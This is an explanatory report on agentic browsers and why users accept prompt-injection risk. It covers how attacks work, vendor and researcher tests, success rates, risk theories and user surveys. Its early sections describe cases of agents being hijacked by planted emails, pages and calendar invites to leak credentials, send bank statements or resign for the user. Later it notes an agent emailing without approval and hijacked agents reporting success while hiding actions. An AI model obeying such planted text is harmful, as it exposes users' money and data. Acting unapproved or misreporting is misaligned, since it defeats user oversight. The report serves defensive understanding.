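# How users weigh convenience against known vulnerabilities in agentic browsers

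## What an agentic browser does and why its main security flaw remains open

An agentic browser is a web browser or browser extension with an AI agent that can carry out tasks on websites for the user, often while logged in to the user's accounts. ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI launched in October 2025, and Perplexity's Comet are standalone browsers. Google has added Gemini to Chrome, Microsoft has added Copilot to Edge, and Anthropic offers Claude for Chrome as an extension. The most capable agents can research a trip, answer email, fill in forms and buy things while the user does something else.

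These products share a security flaw called prompt injection, in which an AI agent mistakes text placed in a page, email or document for instructions and follows it against the user's wishes. Vendors have publicly acknowledged the flaw and outside researchers keep demonstrating it, but people still use the browsers. Their reasons for doing so, and whether their agreement to the risk should be enough, depend a good deal on how the flaw works and how often attacks succeed.

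### One task, step by step

Suppose someone asks the agent to find a restaurant near their hotel, book a table for Saturday and add the booking to their calendar. The browser sends this request to a language model along with the contents of the current page, as text or a screenshot. The model makes a rough plan and returns a single action, such as searching for restaurants in a new tab. The browser performs the action and sends the resulting page back to the model, which chooses the next action. After several rounds, the agent has read some menus and reviews and reached a booking form.

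The booking site recognises the user by a cookie, a small file that marks the browser as already signed in, so the user's name, phone number and perhaps a stored payment card are available to the agent without a password. The calendar opens the same way. In Atlas, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the agent views pages, clicks and types inside the browser much as the user would. Before some consequential steps, such as a purchase, it should show a confirmation prompt, a dialog that pauses the agent until the user approves or refuses the next action. Much of the product's appeal is that the user can look away for the rest of the task.

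### How a page can redirect the agent

Other people wrote most of what the agent read while making that booking. An attacker can plant an instruction for the agent in a review, an advert or an email, sometimes in a form human readers cannot see. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a mild example, an apartment listing that gets the agent to recommend it regardless of what the user asked for. In a worse example, an agent answering the morning's email reads a planted message and sends the user's bank statements to a stranger. The attacker does not have to choose a victim, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that follows its instructions while summarising the mail.

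Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the words on the page in one stream, and its training, rather than a fixed rule, determines which of those words it acts on. Conventional software can keep commands and data in separate channels, which is how engineers dealt with a similar class of attacks on databases. Developers of agents can label page text as untrusted and train the model to give it less authority, but the label is only more input, and the model can still follow instructions it shouldn't. Developers also cannot have the agent ignore every instruction on a page, because it needs some of them to complete its task, such as instructions to choose a date, enter a phone number or press a button to confirm. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes George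 Chalhoub of University College London as saying that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

### What a hijacked agent can reach

A malicious page can do little in an ordinary browser because of the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995. The policy stops content from one origin (roughly, one website) from reading or changing content that belongs to another. It applies between tabs and also when one site appears inside a frame on another site's page, as many adverts do. A malicious page therefore cannot read the balance of a bank account that is open in the next tab.

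An agent works on the user's side of that barrier, so it can read the bank's page and type into the dubious page, just as the user can. If the dubious page hijacks the agent, the agent can carry information between the two sites, which the page could not do itself. The protection between sites then depends on how well the agent resists prompt injection. The damage could extend to anything the user can do while signed in. OpenAI lists forwarding a sensitive email, sending money and deleting files in the cloud as examples.

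In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. They built a set of test pages, some with frames from a different origin, and asked each agent to summarise the pages, answer questions about them or act on them. Four agents read the contents of frames from other origins: Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Comet. Brave's Leo, Edge with Copilot and Firefox's AI Mode did not, although Copilot was the only agent that read several tabs from different sites without asking permission. On Atlas, the researchers also had one site steal data from another.

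They assumed that injections sometimes succeed, as other work had already shown, so they did not try to write a sophisticated one. They asked what the browser around the model would prevent once an injection succeeded. OpenAI declined their report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers called thoughtful responses. According to a later account from the University of Washington, Perplexity also declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. In that account, Kohlbrenner said, "Browser agents aren't ready for the public." Gifts from Microsoft paid for part of the research, and its Edge browser came out as one of the safer products.

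The safer products were also less useful. When the user pressed a button to summarise a page, Firefox's AI Mode, the least risky product in the study, gave the model little more than the text of the outer page. An agent with that little access could not have booked the restaurant. The researchers know of no clear way to close the gaps while keeping what the more powerful agents can do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise the public to be cautious with agentic features, especially Claude for Chrome.

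### A flaw in public view

Vendors have discussed this flaw openly with their customers. In a post on December 22, 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker it had trained to find prompt injections that work on Atlas. The attacker proposes an injection, gets a simulation of how the agent would respond, and tries again. In one case it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name. OpenAI used such findings to retrain the agent and shipped the new version to all Atlas users. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

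OpenAI deserves some credit for openly describing a permanent risk in its own product. But a spokesperson would not say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

Outsiders have easily found further examples. In June 2026 the browser-security company LayerX published a test of five agentic browsers and one extension: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude for Chrome. Its researchers built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, which led the agent to treat the whole session as a game where normal rules did not apply. To win, the agent had to fetch login credentials from the user's work account and hand them over. All six agents did so in a controlled environment, where the credentials were a harmless text file.

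LayerX lists the problem as fixed in Atlas but says Anthropic's attempted patch failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied. LayerX sent its reports between October 2025 and January 2026, so the results describe product versions that were at least five months old when *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported them to a wider readership.

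Researchers have continued to demonstrate attacks on newer versions. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, with Claude for Chrome among the targets. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Artem Chaikin showed attacks on Atlas, Comet and Opera's AI browser. These browsers already labelled web content for the model and asked users for approval, according to a summary of the talk by the security vendor Aviatrix (2026).

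### How often attacks succeed in 2026

A demonstration shows that an attack can work but gives little indication of how often one does. The most useful comparison of success rates comes from tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, and reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs connected two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to the same browser controls, using the versions current on July 17, 2026. It ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud. Each product ran with and without its automated reviewer, a separate model that checks each action the agent proposes and allows or blocks it without asking the user.

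| Model | Automated reviewer | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | On | 0% for each model |
| Latest Claude models, average | Off | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | On | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Off | 19.03% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, these percentages correspond to 42 successful attacks with the reviewer and 137 without it. The reviewer stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the choice of model mattered more, since Claude without a reviewer did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol with one.

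These figures are only a limited guide to the security of Atlas or Claude for Chrome. Trajectory Labs did not test the safeguards that vendors build into their browsers, so the results describe the models and their reviewers in a setup that ordinary users don't have. The company that paid for the test also had the best results. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model that was not tested, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published.

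Zero successes in 720 attempts also doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If all the attempts were independent, the rate could still be as high as about 0.4 percent, and ten runs of the same scenario are hardly independent, so the real margin is wider. The AI Now Institute (2026) has since gotten injections past the automated reviewers of both Claude Code and Codex in a different task, checking outside code for security flaws, with models that included Sonnet 5.

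Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. The security firm Gray Swan uses a set of attacks that worked in public competitions to measure how likely an attacker is to succeed within a given number of tries. In the September 2026 results that Anthropic published, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time on a single try and 1.0 percent within fifteen. For the slightly older Opus 5, the rates were 0.4 and 4.8 percent. Gray Swan ran these tests without the extra protections against injection that Anthropic adds to its products, and most of the successful attacks occurred when the agent was using a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

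Opus 5's results had been better slightly earlier. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's added protections on, compared with 3.7 percent without them, and that Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 2.0 percent of the time within fifteen tries. The Gray Swan figure more than doubled in the September results, which covered 670 additional attacks. Success rates depend on which attacks are tested, and attackers keep developing new ones.

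Attack success rates against Anthropic's models still clearly fell over the year. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Comparisons between companies are less reliable. *Study Finds Four Major AI Labs Use Incompatible Prompt Injection Metrics* (2026) describes an analysis that found no two of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta measured the problem the same way.

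### Harm to real users, and the choice that remains

All of these percentages apply only once an agent has encountered an attack. A user's actual risk also depends on how often that happens, and there is little evidence on this. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique to a significant extent, though it expected them to try. The published break-ins described above were tests. The OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers at Zenity Labs found that a malicious calendar invitation could lead Comet to give up local files and credentials from a password manager. Perplexity issued patches, but some default settings left part of the problem in place. None of these works documents a theft from an actual customer.

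The lack of confirmed victims is only mildly reassuring, because victims can't be relied on to notice an attack. A hijacked agent can finish its task and report success without mentioning that it also forwarded an email. Someone who finds a strange charge a month later has no particular reason to connect it with a restaurant booking the agent made.

So the person deciding whether to hand over that booking knows the benefit quite well, since the agent will save some time today and probably again tomorrow. They also face a small chance of losing money, private correspondence or control of an account, a risk they can't estimate or see when it matters.

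## Theory: four explanations of why people accept a known risk

A simple rule describes the choice facing someone with a restaurant to book. Use the agent for a task if

B > p × L + c

Here B is the value of the time the agent saves, p is the chance that the task ends in harm, L is the size of the loss, and c is the value of the attention the user gives, mostly to confirmation prompts. The expected loss, p × L, is the average loss per task over many tasks.

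Researchers in computer security, psychology, road safety and the economics of privacy have offered four main explanations of why people accept known risks. Most of these explanations are much older than AI agents. Each is a different claim about the terms of the rule, and simple arithmetic helps to show where they conflict.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a user gives an agent 20 tasks a week, each task saves 5 minutes, and the user's time is worth $20 an hour. Over a year, the agent does 1,040 tasks and saves about $1,733 worth of time. If the chance of a harmful hijacking is 1 in 100,000 per task and the loss is $2,000, the expected loss is 2 cents per task, or about $21 a year. If the agent also shows ten confirmation prompts per task and the user spends 5 seconds on each, the prompts take up about $289 worth of time a year.

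The agent is worth using on these numbers. The prompts are harder to justify, since they cost almost 14 times as much as the harm they are meant to prevent. Even if careful reading stopped every hijacking, the user would be $268 a year better off ignoring the prompts.

Each user has about a 1 percent chance of a hijacking in a given year, and most will go many years without one. But a vendor with 10 million such users can expect 104,000 hijackings a year, with losses of $208 million.

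The conclusion depends heavily on p and L. This table gives the expected loss per year for the same 1,040 tasks:

| Chance of harm per task | Loss of $200 | Loss of $2,000 | Loss of $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $2 | $21 | $208 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $21 | $208 | $2,080 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $208 | $2,080 | $20,800 |

Without prompts, the agent stops being worthwhile once the expected loss passes $1,733. Whether the user should read the prompts depends on their catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer refuses. Suppose a careful reader catches half of them and the loss is $2,000. If the risk per task is below about 1 in 3,600, the user does best to use the agent and ignore the prompts. Between 1 in 3,600 and 1 in 720, the user does best to read them. Above 1 in 720, the user should do the task by hand.

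Nobody knows where real users fall on this scale, because p depends partly on how often agents encounter attacks. If one task in a hundred encountered an attack, which is a guess, the 0.1 percent attack success rate that Gray Swan measured for Fable 5.1 would make p 1 in 100,000, the value used here. The 19 percent rate that Trajectory Labs measured for GPT-5.6 Sol without its reviewer would make p about 1 in 525, high enough that the user should stop using the agent. The tests used different attacks and neither covered a finished browser, so these results only indicate how much p could vary.

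The rule also treats a certain loss of $21 as equal to a 1 percent chance of losing about $2,000, though someone with no savings would reasonably disagree. It requires a dollar value for L, which is hard to supply when the loss is a folder of private letters.

### Rational rejection and the compliance budget

Security experts often complain that users are lazy. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who ignore security advice are usually making a sensible trade. Advice costs everyone some effort every day, while an attack harms only a few people. If following the advice lowers the yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, and a victim suffers harm H, then the advice is worth following only if

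ΔCost < Δp × H

Experts had generally asked only whether advice reduced the risk at all, which treats the user's time as free.

Herley's main example was phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into typing in their passwords. Phishing caught about 0.37 percent of users a year. If each victim spent ten hours clearing up, phishing would take an average of 2.22 minutes a year per user. Experts advised people to inspect web addresses for signs of a fake. At a minute a day, this would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long as the time lost to phishing. Herley remarked that much security advice would do more harm than the attacks it targets and "fails to do so only because users ignore it".

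Phishing losses did not change the result, partly because US banks absorbed most of them. Federal rules limited even a careless customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if they reported it within two days. Warnings about website certificates, which are meant to confirm a site's identity, did even worse on Herley's test. He could find no evidence that such a warning had ever saved a user from harm, since phishing sites mostly had no certificates and so triggered no warning.

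In terms of the rule, Herley says that c is larger than experts assume and that p × L is smaller than their warnings imply. The invented user's expected loss of $21 would justify about an hour of attention a year, or 3.6 seconds per task, but ten prompts take 50 seconds. By this reasoning, the user is right to approve the prompts unread, and a vendor that wants people to read them has to show far fewer.

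Herley's arithmetic is convincing, but his claim that users understand the risks better than experts do is less convincing. He concedes that nobody knew how many accounts were compromised because of weak passwords, so users didn't know either. They may have just noticed that nothing bad had happened so far, which is a reasonable guide while a risk is stable but a poor one when attackers find a new method. A bank refund also doesn't help someone whose agent has forwarded their private email, or the people who wrote to them.

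Herley drew on a related idea from *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008). For that study, the researchers interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits for themselves and those they perceived for the company. *The Compliance Budget* proposed that managers treat employees' willingness to comply as a limited budget. According to *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that summarises the study, perceived burden mattered more than measurable burden and built up from one task to the next.

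This makes c depend on what the user has already had to do. The tenth prompt may take the same 5 seconds as the first but feel much more burdensome, and a user who has spent the morning resetting passwords may have little patience left for the agent. Herley adds that once the budget is used up, people can take on new advice only by dropping something else. Employers can restore some of the budget by asking for less. University College London's case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, describes earlier work that found allowing ten login attempts instead of three took less time from employees' main tasks.

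Seventeen interviews suggest that a budget exists but can't show how large it is. The employees also had managers who could insist on compliance, while someone using a browser at home has no manager and may be able to switch to a product that interrupts less.

### Security fatigue and habituation

Security fatigue is weariness with security decisions that leads people to avoid them, give up or take the easiest option. It is close to an overspent compliance budget, but a person on a tight budget can still save their effort for the decisions that matter, whereas a tired person may handle even those badly. In the rule, fatigue raises c, because each further decision feels harder than the time it takes would suggest.

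Habituation is the decline in attention to a warning or prompt as it is repeated, and it can happen to someone who isn't tired. Herley cites research in which repeated false alarms effectively trained people to ignore certificate warnings. Confirmation prompts are likely to have the same problem, since nearly every action an agent proposes is harmless and users are right to approve it.

Habituation changes two terms of the rule. If the invented user learns to approve each prompt in half a second, the yearly cost of the prompts falls from $289 to $29, but the prompts catch very little, so p rises to roughly what it would be without them. The user may not realise this, because pressing the button still feels like checking. A vendor that counts on users to read its prompts will also underestimate p.

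A user who approves everything instantly could therefore be tired, habituated or weighing the risk against the effort of checking. A log of approvals would look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. A change in a stimulus can restore a habituated response, so a redesigned prompt should regain some attention for a while. A tired user needs fewer decisions. A user who is weighing risk against effort will carry on until the risk rises or checking takes less effort.

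### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected. Its best-known advocate is the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman, who studied the safety equipment that US regulators required in cars in the 1960s, including seat belts and padded instrument panels. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that engineers' estimates of the lives saved might be too high, because drivers would respond to the equipment by taking more risk. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, explains that in Peltzman's model, drivers trade safety against what he called driving intensity, which includes speed and thrills. A seat belt makes any given speed less dangerous, so driving faster sacrifices less safety than before, and a rational driver will choose to go faster.

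The model does not specify how much more risk drivers will take, so a driver could use up a small part of the added safety and still be much better off. Peltzman estimated from US accident data for 1947 to 1972 that the response had cancelled out the whole benefit, with fewer deaths among people in cars and more among pedestrians. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected the assumptions, the model and the data, and pointed to other evidence that the standards had saved lives. In a later interview, Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the research "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still argues that people offset some of the protection they receive, and says the debate is about how much.

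*The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (Wilde, 1982) made the stronger claim that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk its members are willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares this target level to the setting on a thermostat. In this theory, people take more risks when they feel safer than their target and more care when they feel less safe, until the risk they perceive matches the target again. Smokers would smoke twice as many cigarettes if each were half as deadly. Safety measures would have a lasting effect only if they changed the target, for example by making careful behaviour more rewarding or less burdensome.

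Supporters of the theory often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, as nervous drivers took more care, but accident rates returned to their old level within about a year. Vrolix notes the basic objection that Wilde never explains in detail how people set their target or how a researcher could measure it. Without a separate measurement of the target, the theory's defenders can explain almost any accident rate by saying that the target must have been at that level.

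In an agentic browser, risk compensation would change how much people delegate and what they expose, which affects both p and L. Suppose the vendor in the example halves the chance of a hijacking, and the user's expected loss falls from $21 to about $10 a year. Feeling safer, the user signs the agent in to another account, which raises the possible loss from $2,000 to $3,000. The expected loss is now about $16, so the user has given up half of the added safety, as Peltzman's model allows. Under Wilde's theory, the user would keep taking on risk until the expected loss returned to $21, perhaps by also delegating about 27 tasks a week instead of 20. The user would then be no safer than before the improvement but would save a third more time, which may be worthwhile.

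Wilde's theory also works only if people notice how often accidents happen. Drivers hear about crashes, but a hijacked agent may leave no sign of what it did. Users would then respond to how safe the product seems. Vrolix describes a model by Klebelsberg in which safety gets worse whenever people's sense of safety grows faster than their actual safety. A well-publicised but minor security update could have that effect.

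In a lecture on injury prevention published in 2000, James Hedlund described risk compensation as the idea that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. He set out four conditions for it, which Vrolix summarises: people must be able to notice the safety measure, it must affect them physically or mentally, they must have a motive to change their behaviour, and they must be free to do so.

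Users of agentic browsers usually have a motive to delegate more, since it saves time, and the freedom to do so, since they decide which accounts to leave signed in. Whether they notice a new defence depends on its design. They won't know that the model has been retrained unless the vendor advertises it. They can't see an automated reviewer working either, but if it replaces confirmation prompts, they will notice that the interruptions have stopped.

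Vrolix reports that drivers compensate more for equipment that prevents accidents, such as antilock brakes, than for equipment that reduces injuries, such as airbags, probably because they can feel the brakes working. If the same holds for agents, users would compensate more for a measure that visibly lowers p than for one that limits L, such as a cap on what the agent can spend.

### The privacy calculus and its biases

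The privacy calculus is the theory that people decide whether to disclose personal information by comparing what they get for it with what they expect to lose. Signing an agent in to an inbox is one such disclosure, and the theory has much the same form as the rule above. An apparent problem for the theory is the privacy paradox, in which people say they are concerned about their data but give it away for small benefits.

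The gap between people's stated concern about privacy and their behavior may not be a paradox. Someone can care a great deal about privacy and still think that saving an hour every week is worth a 1 percent chance of losing some of it. Survey questions about concern usually leave out what people would have to give up to protect their privacy, which is always part of a real choice. If the privacy calculus theory is right, people's choices are a better guide to what they want than their survey answers.

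The other view is that biases distort the calculation. Optimism bias lowers the p that people apply to themselves, because they think of victims as more careless than they are. Present bias gives too much weight to whatever happens now. Economists often model it by multiplying later costs by a factor β between 0 and 1, which turns the rule into

B > β × p × L + c

The time the agent saves and the time the prompts take are both immediate, but a loss would come later, if at all. With a β of 0.5, which halves the weight the user gives to future losses, an expected loss of $21 a year feels like about $10.

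This doesn't change whether the invented user should use the agent, because the benefit was already far larger than the risk, but the bias matters in closer cases. Suppose the browser offers a safer mode that removes the risk of hijacking and adds 2 seconds to each task. It costs about $12 a year in time and prevents $21 in expected losses, so an unbiased user accepts it. The present-biased user values the same protection at $10 and declines. That is a mistake by their own longer-term standards, so their refusal is only weak evidence that they prefer the risk.

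### Predictions that separate the explanations

More than one of these explanations could be true of the same person on the same day, but they predict different responses to four changes a vendor or researcher could make.

| Explanation | More prompts | Better defences | Better-informed users | Safer mode that costs a little time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational rejection | Users skip prompts that cost more than they save | Users check less | Behaviour moves towards the true risk, in either direction | Users accept it if it saves more than it costs |
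| Fatigue and habituation | Users miss harmful actions as well as harmless ones | Little change unless prompts become rarer | Little lasting change | Users accept it if it requires few decisions |
| Risk compensation | Users delegate more if prompts make them feel safe | Users delegate more, or riskier, tasks | More caution if the risk is higher than they thought, less if it is lower | Users accept it, then take more risk elsewhere |
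| Privacy calculus with biases | Users skip prompts because the effort comes now | Little change, since the risk already felt small | Stated concern changes more than behaviour | Many users decline even when it is worth the time |

Most of the explanations predict that users will read less carefully as prompts multiply, so a fall in reading time does little to distinguish them. Researchers can learn more from which prompts people still read. A calculating user should approve calendar entries without looking but stop at a $5,000 transfer. A habituated user is likely to approve the transfer without looking too, especially if its prompt looks like all the others. To test this, a researcher has to plant some harmful actions and measure how often users catch them.

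When defences improve, a rational user and a compensating user may both take less care. Herley's argument concerns effort and gives a user reason to stop checking, whereas Peltzman's also predicts that users will give the browser more tasks and access to more sensitive accounts. Total harm would help to distinguish Peltzman's theory from Wilde's. If the vendor in the example halved the risk per task and nobody changed their behaviour, hijackings would fall from 104,000 a year to 52,000. If users partly compensated by running extra tasks, the number would be between those figures, while Wilde's theory implies that it would return to about 104,000.

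Informing users about a risk could make them use the agent more or less. Someone who had feared a risk of 1 in 1,000 and learned that it was 1 in 100,000 would have good reason to use the agent more. Information about p should also correct some optimism, but it doesn't reduce present bias, and it gives a tired user more to read. Expertise may not help much. *MORPHEUS* (Desolda, Greco and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of malware research in which people with advanced computer knowledge were more vulnerable to attack. The explanations suggested in the review are that they overestimated their knowledge and took more risks, or that they simply encountered threats more often.

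The safer mode is the clearest test in principle. In the example, rational users should accept a mode that removes the risk if it adds less than 3.6 seconds per task, while users with a β of 0.5 should accept it only if it adds less than 1.8 seconds. In practice, nobody knows p well enough to calculate these limits for a real browser.

A researcher can get around this by offering the same mode to two groups, on by default for one and off for the other. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) argues that people are much more likely to act securely when security is the default and acting insecurely takes more effort. Changing a setting might take 30 seconds, or 17 cents of the invented user's time. If most people in both groups keep the setting they were given, the few seconds per task can't explain the difference, because they are the same for both groups. Rational rejection alone would not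 easily explain such a result, while fatigue and present bias would both predict it.

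## Surveys and interviews: what people say about security decisions and AI agents

Much of the evidence for security fatigue comes from 40 interviews that researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) conducted between January and March 2011. The participants lived around Washington, D.C., and in central Pennsylvania, according to eWeek's *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online* (2016). They ranged in age from their 20s to their 60s and had various jobs. The interviewers asked what they did online, how they thought about computer security, and which security tools, icons and terms they knew. The interviewers didn't ask about fatigue, but more than half of the participants alluded to it. Brian Stanton, Mary Theofanos and two colleagues published the results in 2016.

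### Tired or unconvinced

NIST's *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* quotes one participant who had stopped paying attention to warnings because people "get weary from being bombarded". Others complained about forgotten PINs and getting locked out of their own accounts. The researchers attribute this weariness to having more security decisions than people can manage, and think it can make them act on impulse.

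Other participants gave reasons that seem to have little to do with tiredness. Many thought they weren't important enough to attack, and they didn't know anyone who had been hacked. "If they want to steal my blueberry muffin recipe, they can go ahead," one said, according to Dark Reading's *Decision-making overload with passwords, certificates, software updates frustrates users*. Some left security to their bank or online store, and others wondered how they could protect their data when large organisations kept getting hacked.

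These are claims about the terms of the rule B > p × L + c. The muffin baker thinks the loss L is small, people who know no victims think the probability p is small, and people who point to hacked companies doubt that their own effort lowers p by much. Herley made similar arguments on users' behalf. The NIST team concluded that fatigue influences such judgements, since a tired person is more willing to believe that security advice has no benefit. Interviews can't easily separate fatigue from reasoned judgement, because someone who gave up out of tiredness years ago may since have found a good reason for it. Being unimportant gives little protection against prompt injection, since attackers don't have to choose their victims.

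The interviews show that ordinary people can feel this fatigue but not how many do, since a participant who never mentioned it may still have felt it. The complaints NIST published are mostly about remembering and entering passwords. Approving an agent's next step takes less effort but may be required far more often. The team's first recommendation, to limit the number of security decisions people have to make, applies to both passwords and approvals.

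Choi, Park and Jung (2018), in *The role of privacy fatigue in online privacy behavior*, tried to measure a similar weariness about personal data. They surveyed 324 internet users with questions about emotional exhaustion and cynicism, based on burnout research. Fatigue was more strongly related to privacy behaviour than privacy concern was, which might explain why people who worry about privacy often do little to protect it. But the influence could also run the other way, if people become cynical to justify never having protected their data.

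*The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) defines digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. It calls resignation a rational response and argues that routine corporate practices encourage it. The article is theoretical, but Turow, Hennessy and Draper had already surveyed 1,506 US internet users by phone in 2015. More than half did not want to lose control over their information but believed they already had, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans resigned to giving up personal data, study finds*.

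In the same survey, 91 percent disagreed that a discount was a fair exchange for companies collecting information about them without their knowing. That figure probably overstates opposition to the trade itself, because someone could be happy to trade data for a discount and still object to a company taking it secretly.

### Which tasks people would hand over

How much people want an AI agent to do depends on the task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Respondents rated nine tasks from different areas of life by how much of each they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The scale ran from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task). Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health had the lowest average, 1.51. Across all areas, 15 percent of answers were for the entire task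 and 16 percent were for none of it.

Travel and communication are among the main uses of agentic browsers. Opinion was more divided on personal finance, where a hijacked agent could do the most obvious damage. In 17.0 percent of answers, people gave the AI the entire task, and in 18.7 percent they gave it none.

Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much people would delegate. On five-point scales, each extra point of trust was associated with about 0.47 points more delegation. The figure for privacy concern was 0.003 (95 percent confidence interval −0.036 to 0.043), which is effectively zero.

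People may still consider privacy when they delegate. The statistical model compares people who trust the agent equally, so if privacy worries make someone trust an agent less and therefore delegate less, the difference appears as an effect of trust. The privacy questions also covered only data sharing with third parties and profiling, so someone could be unconcerned about both and still be horrified to find that an agent had sent their bank statements to a stranger.

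Wheeler and colleagues also asked people to describe in their own words how the AI should do each task. Many wanted it to help or advise them, but only 8.8 percent of the usable answers explicitly left review, approval or the final decision to the person. The question didn't ask about control, so the other respondents may have assumed they would have it.

People who have just watched an agent act without asking are much more explicit. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students spent about 45 minutes with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, manage files and send email from the user's own computer. None had used it before. Before the session, 15 were concerned about security and unintended actions, 14 about the privacy of their files or accounts, and 13 about accuracy. The students then gave the agent five tasks and rated each from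 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students objected. One of them had told it to send the email and still thought it should have stopped for a review. The researchers had designed the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes. The agent only gave advice in that task, though, and few students felt it should have asked. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want a say over actions they can't undo and that other people will see. The email task also had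 the lowest success rating, which may partly explain the drop in trust.

Afterwards, 18 of the 20 students considered the agent riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but none ruled out using it. Nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday ones. Limiting an agent to low-risk tasks is a sensible response to worry, but it would not show up in a survey that covered only whether people were worried and whether they would use the agent.

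The study used invented files and a test email account, so the students had nothing of their own to lose. They also hadn't had time to get tired of approving the agent's actions. Students who wanted a confirmation prompt before the first email might not read it before the hundredth.

### Which permissions people say they would grant

Programmers who use coding agents have seen many more permission prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them, and 21 percent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said "I stopped caring" because the requests were so similar.

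Most said they still gave important requests more attention. About 77 percent said they looked more closely when a request involved writing or deleting something or gaining higher privileges, and 64 percent said they did so when a request was unexpected. Someone who weighs effort against risk would answer this way, but so might a habituated user who believes they would notice a dangerous request.

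The limits respondents would put on agents don't fit agentic browsers well. In the survey, 59 percent said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, yet answering email is a standard job for a browser agent. Nearly everyone, 98 percent, was more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Planted instructions reach the model through reading, even though reading seems harmless because it changes nothing. The risk is greater for a browser agent, which reads web content written by strangers, than for a coding agent, which a programmer can often confine to one folder where reading is fairly safe.

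In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the US to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide whether it could share particular pieces of information with services such as a travel-booking tool. Participants could allow or refuse sharing, either once or permanently. To encourage caution, the researchers started with questions about privacy and warned participants at every permission question that the assistant might collect data it didn't need. The assistant did ask for unnecessary data in 5 of the 20 questions.

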